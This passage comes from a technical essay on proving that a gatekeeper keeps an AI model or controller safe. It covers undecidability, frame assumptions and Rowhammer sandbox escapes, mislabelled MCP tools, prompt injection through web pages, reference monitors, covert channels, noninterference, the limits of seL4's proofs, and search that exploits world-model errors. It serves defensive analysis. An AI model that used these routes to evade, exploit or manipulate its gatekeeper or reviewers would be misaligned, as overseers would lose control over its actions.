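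For any rulebook that never approves an unsafe program, Pérez-Acle also shows how to write a safe program that the rulebook does not approve. The program searches for a certificate of its own safety and performs the forbidden operation if it finds one. If such a certificate existed, the rulebook would be approving an unsafe program, so the search never succeeds and the program never does anything forbidden. The program is only slightly longer than the code that checks the rulebook's certificates.

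A time limit makes the question answerable, because the gatekeeper can run a copy of the program until the limit and see what happens. But it cannot always get the right answer much faster. A program can calculate the gatekeeper's verdict on itself and then do the opposite, so any verdict on such a program that arrives well before the limit is wrong. In the worst case, a check that is always right takes about as long as running the program in a sandbox, an isolated environment that blocks the forbidden operation.

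Pérez-Acle tested how often the problem arises on 2.2 million random programs, of which 1.6% were unsafe. Running the longest programs, which had 24 instructions, for 8 steps missed 30% of the unsafe ones, and running them for 32 steps missed 0.2%. Running programs for 128 steps missed no unsafe programs of any length. But each of seven gatekeepers that gave a verdict before the time limit was wrong about a program written specifically to defeat it, at all eight time limits tested. A gatekeeper's proof is supposed to hold whatever the guarded system proposes, so the adversarial result is the relevant one.

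The gatekeeper can still give a weaker guarantee. Let P be the set of safe programs and O the programs that it has a duty to permit. It needs a checkable set A with

O ⊆ A ⊆ P.

Everything in A is safe and everything the gatekeeper must permit is in A, but A may leave out many safe programs. For the assistant, A might contain only scripts without loops that call tools from a fixed list. The Linux operating system works this way when it loads small programs known as eBPF into its core, admitting only those it can prove safe.

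A simple set of admitted systems can exclude many safe ones. Pérez-Acle examined every system of up to five states in a simplified model and admitted only those in which the forbidden operation does not appear. This rule admitted 72% of the safe systems with three states but only 47% of those with five.

The assistant's gate can also check each payment or email when the script requests it, instead of judging the whole program before it runs. The theorem does not apply to this method, because the gate changes what the program does rather than predicting it. But the gate may stop a script halfway, as with the cancelled hotel booking.

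Designers can also write some requirements in a form that evidence can confirm. It is not always possible to certify that a program will never do something, but running a program is enough to confirm that it calls an audit function before its first change to a file. Meeting such a requirement may not prevent harm. The forbidden operation in the theorem is also a specified event, and someone still has to work out which events cause harm.

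### The frame assumption

Every world model lists some effects of an action and leaves out the rest. When a robot arm moves a cup, the model updates the positions of the arm and the cup. It does not update the position of a lamp on the same bench, so the proof assumes the lamp has not moved. This frame assumption is that whatever the model does not list as changed stays as it was. If the state consists of variables x₁ to xₙ, and W(u) is the list of variables that action u can change in the model, the assumption is that every variable outside W(u) keeps its value. In 1969, John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described the difficulty of expressing this assumption in logic and named it the frame problem.

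A proof needs some assumption of this kind, because if any action might change anything, no action is provably safe. But the assumption is about the world and can be false. For example, the arm might catch the lamp's cable and pull the lamp onto someone's foot. The world would then be in a state that the model rules out, so the model would not be a sound abstraction.

### Rowhammer

The frame assumption seems well suited to computer memory. Programmers assume that reading an address changes nothing and that writing to an address changes only that address. If a gatekeeper confines a program to one region of memory, the safety of everything outside that region, possibly including the gatekeeper itself, depends on this assumption.

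The main memory of most computers, DRAM, stores each bit as electric charge in a cell. The cells leak, so the memory restores their charge about every 64 milliseconds. They are arranged in rows, and reading a cell requires opening its whole row. Opening the same row again and again makes the cells in neighbouring rows leak faster, and some lose their bit before the memory restores their charge. This effect is called Rowhammer.

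Yoongu Kim, Onur Mutlu and colleagues measured this effect in *Flipping Bits in Memory Without Accessing Them* (2014), using a test rig to open one row of memory repeatedly and check for changed bits elsewhere. Of 129 memory modules from three major manufacturers, 110 had errors, including every module made in 2012 and 2013. In the most vulnerable module, 139,000 accesses were enough to cause errors, and a computer can make that many well within 64 milliseconds. Up to one cell in 1,700 was susceptible. The researchers also caused errors on ordinary Intel and AMD computers with a short program that kept reading two addresses and clearing them from the processor's cache, so that every read went to the memory.

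A gatekeeper that checked each of these reads would permit them all, because the program reads only addresses it is allowed to read. The harm comes from the number of reads, as with the twenty payments of £200. The affected bits may belong to another program.

Mark Seaborn and Thomas Dullien, of Google's security team, used Rowhammer in 2015 to get past a gatekeeper. Native Client, then part of the Chrome browser, checked a program's code before running it and accepted only instructions that could not leave a sandbox. Seaborn and Dullien wrote a program that passed the check and then used Rowhammer to flip bits in its own approved code, and the changed instructions let it escape. The check had been correct for the code as submitted but did not cover the changes made afterwards.

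Newer memory proved more sensitive. Jeremie Kim, Patel and colleagues reported in *Revisiting RowHammer* (2020) that 9,600 accesses were enough to flip a bit in the most vulnerable chip they tested. Manufacturers have added defences, but in 2025 researchers at ETH Zurich and Google flipped bits in all 15 of the SK Hynix DDR5 modules they tested. Their Phoenix attack took control of a computer in as little as 109 seconds.

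A designer can respond by changing the model or the hardware. In the model, W(u) for a memory access would have to include the neighbouring rows, and the gatekeeper would have to count accesses. The hardware can count them more easily. In 2024 the standards body JEDEC added an option to the DDR5 standard in which the memory counts how often each row opens, so that it can restore the neighbours in time. This count is a running total with a cap, like the one on transfers. If the cap is low enough for the chip, the frame assumption is true again for software.

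### What software tools declare and what they do

An assistant's tools can have much more ordinary side effects than Rowhammer. Many assistants connect to their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, according to Granados (2026). Each tool comes from a server, often run by another company, with a name, a list of inputs and a plain-language description. A gate usually has only these to predict what a call will do. The predictions matter more as tools gain power. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (2026) cites an analysis by Stein of 177,436 tools, in which tools that directly change something outside the assistant rose from 27% to 65% of tool use between November 2024 and February 2026.

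Since March 2025, a server has also been able to attach four yes-or-no hints to each tool. The protocol's maintainers explain what the hints mean and what a client, the program that connects the assistant to the tool, should assume if one is missing (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

| Hint | Question | Assumed answer if missing |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | Does the tool leave its surroundings unchanged? | No |
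| Destructive | Can it destroy things as well as add them? | Yes |
| Idempotent | Is it safe to repeat the same call? | No |
| Open-world | Does it deal with outside parties? | Yes |

The default answers are a cautious over-approximation of what a tool might do. A gate that follows them treats an unlabelled tool as one that might delete files or send data to strangers, and it may have to ask the user before every call. The hints allow the gate to be less restrictive, so safety depends on whether the hints are true.

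The maintainers say that the hints guarantee nothing. A server can label a tool read-only even if the tool deletes the user's files. *Class ToolAnnotations*, a page of the Model Context Protocol's software documentation, tells clients never to base decisions about using a tool on hints from a server they do not trust.

Even if all four hints are true, they don't specify which things a tool can change, and a gate that relies on the frame assumption needs that information. For example, a tool that only adds things might add an event to a calendar or a stranger to the list of people who can read the calendar.

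Many tools have no hints. In July 2026 Trofimov and Novikov collected the labels of 98,291 tools from servers in the protocol's official registry, without calling any of the tools. They found at least one hint on 74% of the tools, but a single publisher had supplied 45% of the tools, all labelled with the same kind of template. Among the other tools, 47% had no hints. The destructive hint does not apply to a tool labelled read-only, and only 13% of all the tools had a destructive hint that applied. The protocol's latest revision is dated 28 July 2026, a day after the census, so these figures describe tools built for earlier versions.

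The plain-language descriptions can be wrong too. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, compared tools' descriptions with their code, using two tests for inconsistency. One is whether the tool does the job described. A tool in their collection was described as reporting the weather but looked up exchange rates. The other is whether the tool's actual effects go beyond the declared ones, which applies the condition for a sound abstraction to the tool's description.

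Shi and colleagues used a language model to compare each tool's description with its code. A program collected the tool's main function and the helper functions it called. The researchers asked the model whether the description and code agreed and, separately, whether they disagreed, and used a third question to settle any conflict. Of 17,030 tools with usable descriptions, the model flagged 1,907, or 11%. In about a quarter of these, the main problem was undeclared side effects, including changes to stored data, heavy use of computing resources, and sending data to outside parties. More than a third of the servers had at least one flagged tool.

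The true number is probably higher. The researchers checked 200 flagged and 200 unflagged tools by hand and found 8 false alarms and 5 misses. They report that the method finds 97% of inconsistent tools, but half the tools in that sample were flagged, whereas unflagged tools are about eight times as common overall. If 2.5% of all unflagged tools are inconsistent, as in the sample, the total is around 2,200 tools, or 13%, and the method found about five-sixths of them. This estimate is rough because it rests on only five misses. Reading a tool's code also doesn't reveal what happens within any outside service the tool calls.

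A gatekeeper can work as designed and still fail if a tool is labelled wrongly. *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) describes a gatekeeper for assistants whose read-only mode blocks every tool that lacks a read-only flag. This check does not stop a flagged tool that also writes to a file. Jin and colleagues do not trust descriptions from outside servers and claim no formal guarantee of safety, but they assume that the operating system behaves as documented, a frame assumption of the kind that Rowhammer breaks.

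Even if each tool is labelled correctly, the labels don't show what the tools can do together. A tool that searches the user's emails may be harmless by itself, but the assistant might also have tools that read web pages and send messages in the same session. A web page could then contain hidden instructions to find a password in the emails and send it to the page's author. The developer Simon Willison calls this combination of private data, untrusted content and outside communication the "lethal trifecta". The Model Context Protocol maintainers conclude that the risk depends on the whole session and that hints on one tool cannot express it. A gate could track the risk by recording that the assistant has read an untrusted page and, from then on, asking the user before the assistant sends anything out.

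The maintainers recommend network controls and sandboxes for firm guarantees, since these restrict what a tool can do regardless of its label. If the operating system denies a weather tool access to the disk, the tool cannot store the user's city there. But it needs a network connection to fetch the forecast, and it could use the same connection to send the city to an advertiser.

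## The premise that every action channel is known and guarded

A weather tool that passes the user's city to an advertiser affects the world without going through the gatekeeper. The gatekeeper theorem assumes that the guarded system cannot do this. In the theorem, the next state is f(x, u, d), where u is the action that the gatekeeper executes and d is a disturbance from the set D. Suppose the guarded system can also take an action w that bypasses the gatekeeper. The next state then depends on w as well, and the theorem still applies only if some disturbance in D could have had the same effect. A set D that allows for small vibrations covers a robot's control program that can make the bench vibrate slightly, but no reasonable D covers a program that can send its own commands to the motors.

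Designers often state the premise as "the AI can act only through the gate". This combines three claims:

- *The list of action channels is complete.* The designer knows every route that somebody built and the guarded system can use to change something outside itself, such as a tool, a file or a network connection.
- *The gatekeeper guards every channel on the list.* No use of a listed channel bypasses it.
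- *No side channel exists.* There is no route of influence or information that the design did not intend.

Each claim can fail while the other two hold. If the designer of an assistant's gate lists email and payments but forgets that the calendar tool sends invitations to strangers, the list is incomplete. If the mail program resends failed messages without sending them through the gate, and the assistant can edit the folder that holds them, email is listed but unguarded. If another program on the same computer slows down whenever the assistant is busy, that program receives information that nobody meant to send. The claims also need different evidence, since a search for forgotten tools would not reveal the editable folder or the slowdown.

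### The reference monitor

The first two claims together amount to complete mediation. In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, reported on what this would take if one of those people wrote programs to attack the system. The proposed answer was the reference monitor, which has to meet three conditions:

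- Nobody can tamper with it.
- The system always invokes it.
- It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

Anderson applied these conditions to GCOS III, the operating system of a Honeywell computer. The hardware checked that each user's program stayed within its own region of memory. But programs read and wrote files by calling the operating system, most of which ran with that check suspended, so the system did not always invoke the check. The operating system itself did not qualify as a reference monitor either, because with its supporting software it had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, too many to analyse completely, and testers had already broken into it.

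If the check has to be suspended for a program, Anderson counts that program as part of the security mechanism, so it must also be tamper-proof and small. By this standard, the mail program that resends messages without a check is part of the assistant's gatekeeper, and a proof must cover its code as well as the gate's.

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) defines complete mediation as the principle that the system must check every access to every object. This includes access during start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance, when a gate that works at other times might not be running. The system also needs a reliable way to identify who made each request. Saltzer and Schroeder were wary of reusing the result of an earlier check, because the authority behind it may have changed.

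"Every object" can only mean every object on the designer's list. Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, describes an important omission from Bell and La Padula's influential model of military computer security. The model prevents secrets from leaking through any object that it includes, such as a file. It did not include the table of permissions, which is the gate's own record, and two of the published rules for operating the system let information leak through that table.

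### Granting permissions by name

A designer can list either what the guarded system must not use or what it may use. Suppose an assistant has 40 tools and the designer forbids the six that can send data to strangers. If an update adds a 41st tool that can also send data to strangers, the assistant can use it at once because it is not on the forbidden list. If the designer had instead listed the 34 permitted tools, the gate would block the new one. Jin and colleagues list this kind of growth among the threats to assistants, since a plugin, a tool server or a helper agent can give an assistant more ways to act than its user expected.

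Saltzer and Schroeder recommend listing what is permitted rather than what is forbidden because the designer's mistakes are then easier to notice. Somebody soon finds that a useful tool missing from the permitted list doesn't work, whereas everything appears to work normally when a dangerous tool is missing from a forbidden list.

A list of permissions works only if the guarded system cannot use anything it lacks permission for. On most computers, a program starts with the rights of the user who runs it and can open any file that user could open, just by naming it. Security engineers call this ambient authority. A gate may control all 34 tools without controlling which files a tool opens.

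Capability systems remove ambient authority. Saltzer and Schroeder define a capability as an unforgeable ticket that proves its holder may use a particular object. Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, explains how capabilities work in seL4, a small kernel (the part of an operating system that controls the hardware). At start-up, the kernel gives the first program capabilities for all the free memory. That program can pass capabilities to other programs, with the same rights or fewer, and can later revoke them. A program cannot use an object without a capability for it.

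The designer can therefore calculate the list of channels instead of trying to remember them all. The calculation starts with the capabilities a program holds, adds any that another program could pass to it through those capabilities, and repeats until it finds no new ones. The result includes every object the program could ever reach through the kernel.

The designer could put the assistant's language model in a program whose only capability lets it exchange messages with the gate. Only the gate would hold the capabilities for email and payments. The list of the assistant's channels would then have one entry, the channel to the gate. In a fixed design like this, a start-up program can hand out the capabilities according to a written description. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* reports a proof that, for some configurations, the resulting system matches the description.

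Capabilities also prevent the *confused deputy* problem, in which someone tricks a privileged program into using its rights on their behalf. Suppose the mail program can read all the user's files, and the assistant asks it to attach one that the assistant isn't allowed to open. If the mail program uses its own rights to open the file, it will attach it. If it requires the assistant to supply a capability for the file, the request fails because the assistant doesn't have one.

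The calculated list covers only routes through the kernel. Some devices, such as network cards, can write to memory directly. The kernel's proofs assume that such devices are absent or do not misbehave, according to the seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume*. Many computers have a unit that restricts which memory a device can reach, but none of the verified versions of the kernel takes this unit into account, according to the foundation's *Verified Configurations*.

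### Interpreters, web connections and people

Some channels can carry almost anything, so we learn little about what the guarded system can do by listing and guarding them. A code interpreter, for example, runs any program the assistant writes. Anderson noticed a similar difficulty in 1972. A system that answered only fixed kinds of query could be made secure on existing computers, as long as nobody had hidden a flaw in the software beneath it, but no available system was secure enough once users could write their own programs.

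Turing's result on the halting problem means that no gate can read programs in advance and approve exactly the safe ones. The gate can instead check each action as the program requests it, provided that the interpreter running the program has no capability except to call the gate. The proof then relies on the sandbox around the interpreter rather than on anyone's understanding of the program.

A web connection is harder to divide into separate permissions. Permission to visit 20 websites includes permission to do whatever those sites let a visitor do, such as place an order or post a comment. Even a request to read a page contains text that the assistant chose, and the site's owner decides what the site does with that text. In October 2026 Anthropic reported that its models had taken unintended actions on live websites.

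A stricter gate permits only specific operations, each with a fixed set of choices. It might let the assistant request a weather forecast for any of 1,000 towns and nothing else. Each request then carries at most log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits, compared with thousands for a page of free text. The forecast provider could learn which town the user lives in, but one request could not hold a full address and a list of appointments.

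The assistant's replies to its user are an action channel too, because the user may act on them. Suppose the assistant writes that a £5,000 bill is overdue, and the user pays it through a banking app. The assistant has caused a payment five times the daily cap, although the gate never received a payment proposal. *Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) acknowledges a related limit, that its formal model does not describe information users obtain outside the system.

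The designer could require the specification to hold no matter what the user does after reading a reply, but the gate would then have to block nearly every reply. Limiting the assistant to a few fixed sentences would make it much less useful. Where possible, it is better to place the gate at the thing that needs protection. If the bank enforces the £1,000 cap on the account, the cap applies whether the assistant or the user requests the payment. For many other harms, such as those caused by following bad medical advice, there is no such place to put a gate.

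Some gates refer difficult cases to a person, who then becomes part of the gatekeeper. If the reviewer relies on the assistant's explanation, the assistant can influence the verdict, and the gate may no longer meet Anderson's condition that nobody can tamper with it. The designer can reduce this risk by showing the reviewer the amount, the recipient and the payment history from the gate's own records.

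### The confinement problem

A guarded system that cannot send an email might still leak a secret. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) considers a customer who runs someone else's program on confidential data and wants to be sure that it cannot pass the data to the program's owner. Unlike a miscalculation, which gives the customer a wrong answer as evidence, a leak usually leaves no sign.

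Lampson sorted the possible leaks into three categories. *Storage channels* are places, such as files, that the program can write to and someone else can read. *Legitimate channels* are outputs the program is supposed to produce, such as the bill for its services, but that can also carry extra information. *Covert channels* are effects never meant to carry information, such as the way a program's demands on the computer change how fast other programs run.

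A program that could call no other program, not even the operating system, would satisfy Lampson's rule of total isolation, but it would be useless for most purposes. Under a more practical rule, a confined program may call only programs that are trusted or also confined. The operating system has to be trusted, so someone must find and close every channel through it. Lampson doubted that any rigorous method could identify every channel in even a moderately complex system. His paper lists only the leaks he could think of, and automated searches have since found channels that no designer planned.

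For the channels that designers know about, Lampson proposed a principle called masking, under which the customer determines everything that the program puts into them. The bill is one such channel. As with company purchase orders, the supplier publishes its prices, the customer works out the bill from them, and the supplier can refuse the job. Because the program has no influence over the bill, it cannot hide anything in it.

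### Noninterference

Goguen and Meseguer defined precisely what it means for no information to pass from one group of users to another. The first group does not interfere with the second if nothing the first group does affects what the second group sees. Rushby's version is easier to work with.

Let α be a sequence of actions by all the users of a system, and let do(α) be the state of the system afterwards. For each user v, a policy states which users may influence v. Let purge(α, v) be the sequence α with the actions of everyone else deleted. The system is secure if

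output(do(α), a) = output(do(purge(α, v)), a)

for every sequence α, every user v and every action a that v might take next. In other words, v gets the same result as if the users who may not influence v had done nothing.

Suppose a user tells the assistant one of two secrets, "I am diabetic" or "I am not diabetic". The assistant stores a private reminder only in the first case. An outside supplier, whom neither the user nor the assistant is allowed to influence, then asks the system for a receipt. The table shows the number on the receipt when receipts and reminders share a counter and when they don't.

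| What happened before | Separate counters | Shared counter |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 17 | 17 |
| The user said "not diabetic" | 17 | 17 |
| The user said "diabetic", and the assistant stored a reminder | 17 | 18 |

Purging removes everything the user and the assistant did, so all three rows must match the first. They match when the counters are separate, and the supplier can't tell from the receipt which secret is true. If the counter is shared, the supplier can infer the secret from a receipt numbered 18, even though the system never sent the supplier any medical information.

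Checking every possible sequence is impractical, so Rushby proves that some simpler conditions are sufficient. Each user has a list of storage locations they can observe and a list of those they can alter. If u can alter a location that v can observe, the policy must allow u to influence v. If the policy allows u to influence v, then v must be able to observe everything u can. The shared counter breaks the first condition, because the assistant can alter it and the supplier can observe it.

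Rushby's proof also assumes that a user's results depend only on the locations the user is listed as observing. If the designer forgets to list the counter, both conditions may seem to hold, but this assumption is false. A noninterference proof therefore also depends on a complete list, in this case of everything that can hold information.

The definition needs a change to fit a gatekeeper, because the assistant must be able to affect the outside world through the gate but in no other way. The basic definition would forbid even effects through the gate, since deleting the assistant's proposals changes which emails arrive. Rushby adopts a correction by Haigh and Young, which deletes an assistant's action only if the gate does nothing afterwards that could have passed on its influence. Under the corrected definition, the assistant can have no effect on the outside until the gate acts.

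This definition covers both complete mediation and the absence of side channels, for everything in the model. It does not require the gate to make good decisions, which Rushby treats as a separate problem. Suppose the gate blocks an email containing a secret and then sends an unrelated one. The definition keeps the blocked proposal in the sequence because the gate acted after it. The definition would therefore still be satisfied if the second email contained the secret, and only a separate proof about the gate can rule that out.

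In *Noninterference specifications for secure systems*, Nelson, Bornholt and colleagues compared the definitions of noninterference used for a range of verified systems. They found that the definitions differed, often in small ways that make their security implications harder to understand. Two systems with proofs of "noninterference" may therefore offer different protection.

### What the seL4 proofs cover

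The seL4 kernel has some of the strongest proofs of this kind for software in practical use. Machine-checked proofs show that its roughly 10,000 lines of code follow their specification, and that a program running on it cannot alter another program's data or learn its secrets without permission. For some configurations, the proofs extend to the binary code that the processor runs. The seL4 Foundation reports no case of the verified code violating its specification since the first proof in 2009. Over the same period, developers found small defects in every kind of code the proofs leave out.

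The table applies these results to a gatekeeper and a guarded system that run as separate programs on seL4.

| Question | What the proofs establish |
|---|---|
| Can the guarded system alter the gatekeeper's memory? | No, if the designer has given it no write access |
| Can it learn the gatekeeper's secrets from data stored in the kernel? | No, if the two programs are in separate scheduling domains |
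| Can it learn them from how long operations take? | Nothing |
| Can a device overwrite the gatekeeper? | Nothing, because they assume that no device misbehaves |
| Does the kernel start correctly? | Nothing about roughly 1,200 lines of start-up code |
| Do the answers hold on several processor cores? | Nothing yet, though work is under way |
| Does the gatekeeper judge proposals correctly? | Nothing, because its code is not part of the kernel |

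The proofs don't cover timing because they rely on a formal description of the processor's instructions that deliberately leaves out how long each one takes. Two runs that differ only in speed are identical in this description. If the supplier's receipt has the number 17 whether or not the user is diabetic, but takes longer to arrive when the user is, the system satisfies noninterference in the model. Anyone who times the receipt can still learn whether the user is diabetic.

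The seL4 Foundation's confidentiality proof assumes that the hardware model includes every relevant information channel, and the foundation says it knows this assumption is false. The proof is still valid, but it covers only the channels in the model.

Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project* reports that researchers have evaluated mechanisms that would prevent timing channels between separate parts of a system, and are now expressing the correctness of those mechanisms in a form suitable for proof. In March 2026 Heiser described this work as still in progress. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News* has since announced the completed confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm processors, but the latest announcements include no proof about timing. Version 17.0.0 of the kernel fixed several problems in code that the proofs do not cover, including a number that Anthropic had reported.

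A guarded system that shares a processor with the gatekeeper can also delay the gatekeeper's checks by keeping the processor busy. A version of seL4 for real-time systems lets the designer limit each program's share of processor time. In Heiser's example, a network driver is allowed to use 2 microseconds in every 10, which leaves 80% of the processor's time for other work. The seL4 Foundation has announced a proof that this version follows its specification on RISC-V processors. The designer of a gatekeeper still has to work out how much time its checks need.

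### Limiting a channel that remains

Designers can remove some timing channels, but often only by making the system much slower. Suppose a system usually replies within 0.1 seconds but sometimes takes up to 10. If it sends every reply after exactly 10 seconds, the timing reveals nothing, but most replies take at least 100 times as long. Lampson mentioned similar remedies, such as slowing a program down or adding unnecessary disk activity, and warned that they might reduce performance a lot.

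According to lecture slides from Purdue University, Steven Lipner's 1975 comment on Lampson's note argued that designers can close storage and legitimate channels with little loss of speed, but that closing covert channels appears to slow the system unreasonably. In principle, the system could give each user a virtual clock that depended only on that user's own activity. But users can also judge time from outside the system, and a virtual clock cannot change that.

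Lampson's less demanding alternative is to limit how much information a channel can carry. Suppose the system releases its replies only on whole seconds, from 1 to 10. Most replies then take 1 second. Each reply has ten possible arrival times, so its timing carries at most log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits.

How much this protects depends on the secret. An observation with k possible results can multiply an outsider's chance of guessing a secret on the first try by at most k. If each reply has ten possible results, the chance of guessing a random four-digit PIN is 1 in 10,000 at first and at most 1 in 1,000 after one reply. After four replies the limit reaches certainty and guarantees nothing. A random 128-bit encryption key keeps some guaranteed protection through 38 replies, and the designer can replace the key before that protection runs out. If the secret is only whether the user is away this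 week, one reply is enough to remove the guarantee.

The limit also applies only to channels the designer has identified. If the length of a reply also varies with the secret, a calculation based on arrival times understates the leak.

Some gatekeepers don't have to limit such leaks. The robot arm's specification requires the arm to stop before anyone can touch it, and this can still hold if an outsider can tell from the arm's timing what it is assembling. Side channels matter to that proof only if they can move the arm, delay the gatekeeper or distort its readings. But any leak of the user's address breaks the rule that no stranger may learn it.

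### What a verdict reveals

A gatekeeper creates an information channel because its verdicts can reveal the information they depend on. Suppose two assistants work for different people in a company, and one £1,000 daily cap covers their combined payments to a supplier. The first assistant has paid nothing today. It proposes a £400 payment, and the gate blocks it. This reveals to the first assistant that the second has already paid more than £600. If the gate instead substitutes the largest payment the cap allows, and that payment is £300, it shows that the second has paid exactly £700.

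In Lampson's terms, verdicts are a legitimate channel, like the bill. The designer can't close this channel because the guarded system usually has to find out whether its action took place, but the form of the verdict limits how much it can reveal. A plain yes or no carries at most 1 bit, while a substituted payment in whole pounds, from £0 to £1,000, can carry almost 10. Lampson noted that suitably restricting a bill's format could limit it to a few bits or tens of bits, and that reducing this to zero would take more far-reaching measures.

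The designer could take such a measure for the two assistants by giving each a separate cap of £500, so that neither one's verdicts depend on the other's payments. The first assistant would then learn nothing new from a verdict, since it already knows what it has paid. The company would lose some flexibility, because neither assistant could use what the other left unspent.

Revealing the gate's verdicts to the guarded system matters when the rule is about secrecy, or when the gate makes mistakes that the system could learn to recognise. A series of n yes-or-no verdicts can distinguish up to 2ⁿ possibilities, so 20 of them can distinguish about a million. Revealing verdicts does not weaken a proof that total payments stay below a cap, because that proof already covers every sequence of proposals.

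Explanations add to this. If the gate chooses from eight reasons each time it blocks a proposal, each refusal can carry up to 3 bits. Reasons are useful, because an assistant told that a recipient is not on the approved list can ask the user to add them instead of trying again. The gate could send the reason only to the user, but the user would then have to step in whenever the assistant made an ordinary mistake.

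## Model errors that the guarded system can find

A gatekeeper that makes one mistake in a thousand test cases may make far more in use, because the guarded system chooses the cases it has to judge. The argument for this has three premises:

- *The model is wrong in places.* The gatekeeper permits some plans that are in fact unsafe.
- *The guarded system searches.* It compares many plans and proposes the one that does best on its objective.
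- *Some errors help.* Some wrongly permitted plans do better on that objective than the safe ones.

If all three are true, the gatekeeper wrongly permits plans chosen by the system more often than plans picked at random. This is so even if the system doesn't intend it or know that there is a gatekeeper.

*RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) gives a maze example in which a faulty model includes a 3-step route to the goal that passes through a wall, while the real route takes 7 steps. A planner that looks for the shortest route picks the impossible one. If the model had instead contained an extra wall, the planner would only have taken a detour. A search therefore favours errors that make a plan look better than it is. For the robot arm, the fastest path often passes close to a person, so a model error that permits such a path saves time.

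### One plan in a thousand

Suppose the gatekeeper wrongly judges one plan in a thousand to be safe, and the guarded system compares 5,000 independent plans. The probability that the gatekeeper wrongly judges at least one of them to be safe is 1 − 0.999^5,000, or 99.3%.

On average, five of the 5,000 plans are wrongly permitted, but the system might not choose one of them. If the errors are unrelated to the objective, the probability that the best plan is one of those five is 5 in 5,000, which is still one in a thousand. If wrongly permitted plans always score higher on the objective than correctly permitted ones, the system chooses one whenever one exists.

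| Plans compared | Chance of choosing a wrongly permitted plan if errors are unrelated to the objective | Chance if such a plan always scores best |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 63.2% |
| 5,000 | 0.1% | 99.3% |

Most real cases should lie between these extremes. If each wrongly permitted plan is 100 times as likely to score best as an ordinary plan, the figure for 5,000 plans is about 9%. This calculation also assumes that the plans are independent. If the system compares 5,000 slight variations on one plan, the gatekeeper may be wrong about nearly all of them or about none.

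Trying again after each block has a similar effect. Suppose the arm's 1,000 fastest paths all pass too close to a person, and the gatekeeper catches each one with probability 99.9%, independently of the others. If the system proposes paths from fastest to slowest until one is allowed, there is a 63% chance that an unsafe path gets through. If the gatekeeper stopped the arm after ten blocked proposals, the chance would be 1%.

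### Evolved circuits and a simulated aircraft

Evolutionary search, which makes random changes to a design and keeps the versions that score best, has found designs that rely on physical effects missing from engineers' models. In 1996 Adrian Thompson, at the University of Sussex, used it to configure a reprogrammable chip to tell two tones apart, testing every candidate on the chip itself. Some cells in the final circuit had no wired path to the output, yet the circuit worked less well when Thompson held them at a constant value. It also worked less well on another part of the same chip. A model in which cells affect one another only through their wiring could not have predicted this.

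In 2002 Jon Bird and Paul Layzell tried to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that generates a regular signal. One of the resulting circuits instead picked up radio waves from a nearby computer and amplified them. The score depended only on the output, so a signal from outside the circuit counted as success.

Both circuits used real physical effects that their designers had not planned for, much like side channels. A search can also exploit effects that exist only in a model. Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune and colleagues collected examples in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018). In one, Robert Feldt evolved programs to brake aircraft landing on a carrier. Some programs applied a force too large for the simulator to store, and the simulator recorded it as zero. These programs got perfect scores for gentle landings, although the force would have wrecked a real aircraft. Lehman and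 colleagues chose their examples because they were surprising, so the collection does not show how common such cases are.

### Longer searches in learned world models

Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured how often a search ends in actions whose effects the model predicts wrongly. They tested planners that use learned world models to choose actions. In one task, Wall, the planner has to steer through a door between two rooms. It draws 300 action sequences at random, keeps the 30 that the model rates best, draws 300 more around those, and repeats this for 30 rounds.

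The researchers ran the current plan in a simulator after each round. Success rose to 56% of 148 problems after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60. The model's predicted result kept improving over the 30 rounds. The planner found a working plan for 122 problems at some point, but its final plan failed on 64 of them.

Tian and colleagues tested 13 combinations of model, task and planner. In seven, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. In the other six, it failed on at most 8% of them, and in two of those six it failed on none.

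Restricting the actions to the range in the training data reduced the loss on Wall from 52% to 37%. On a task in which a robot arm moves a cube, the loss stayed at 16%, because unusual combinations of ordinary actions still caused prediction errors. The researchers also couldn't reliably identify failing plans from the model's predictions, because the search had selected plans whose predictions looked right. A small second network that infers the actions from the predicted states worked better. Penalising plans whose actions did not match the inferred ones raised success on Wall to 76%.

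How a planner searches also affects whether it finds the model's errors. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues, 2025) compares two planners on a maze task. One repeatedly adjusted its actions in whatever direction most improved the model's prediction, and its final plans scored well under the model but missed the goal. The other drew random samples, as in the Wall experiment, and its predictions stayed close to the real results. *Dream-MPC* (2026) reports only small differences between predicted and actual results on a task of swinging up a jointed pendulum, probably because the planner looked only a short way ahead and replanned at every step.

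All these planners searched the model directly. A guarded system could do the same if it had a copy of the gatekeeper's model, or a model with similar mistakes because it was built from the same data. Some gatekeepers also search their own models for the acceptable action closest to a rejected one, and may choose an action that only appears acceptable.

A theorem in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) suggests that designers can rarely remove every such error. If a model's ranking of policies differs at all from the true ranking, and neither ranking treats all policies as equal, then any sufficiently rich set of policies contains a pair that the model puts in the wrong order, even if all the policies in the set are close to the best possible. The ranking could be by safety as well as by performance. But the theorem establishes only that such a pair exists, and the difference between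 the two policies may be tiny.

The paper therefore also calculates how far ahead a system can plan before large mistakes in ranking become possible. Each step earns a reward between 0 and 1. Let δ be the model's largest error in the probability of any outcome, over all states and actions. Let ε be the designer's tolerance, so that a mistake is large if the model prefers one policy by more than ε when the other is really better by more than ε. No large mistake is possible if the planning horizon is at most

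H = ((1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)) / 2 steps.

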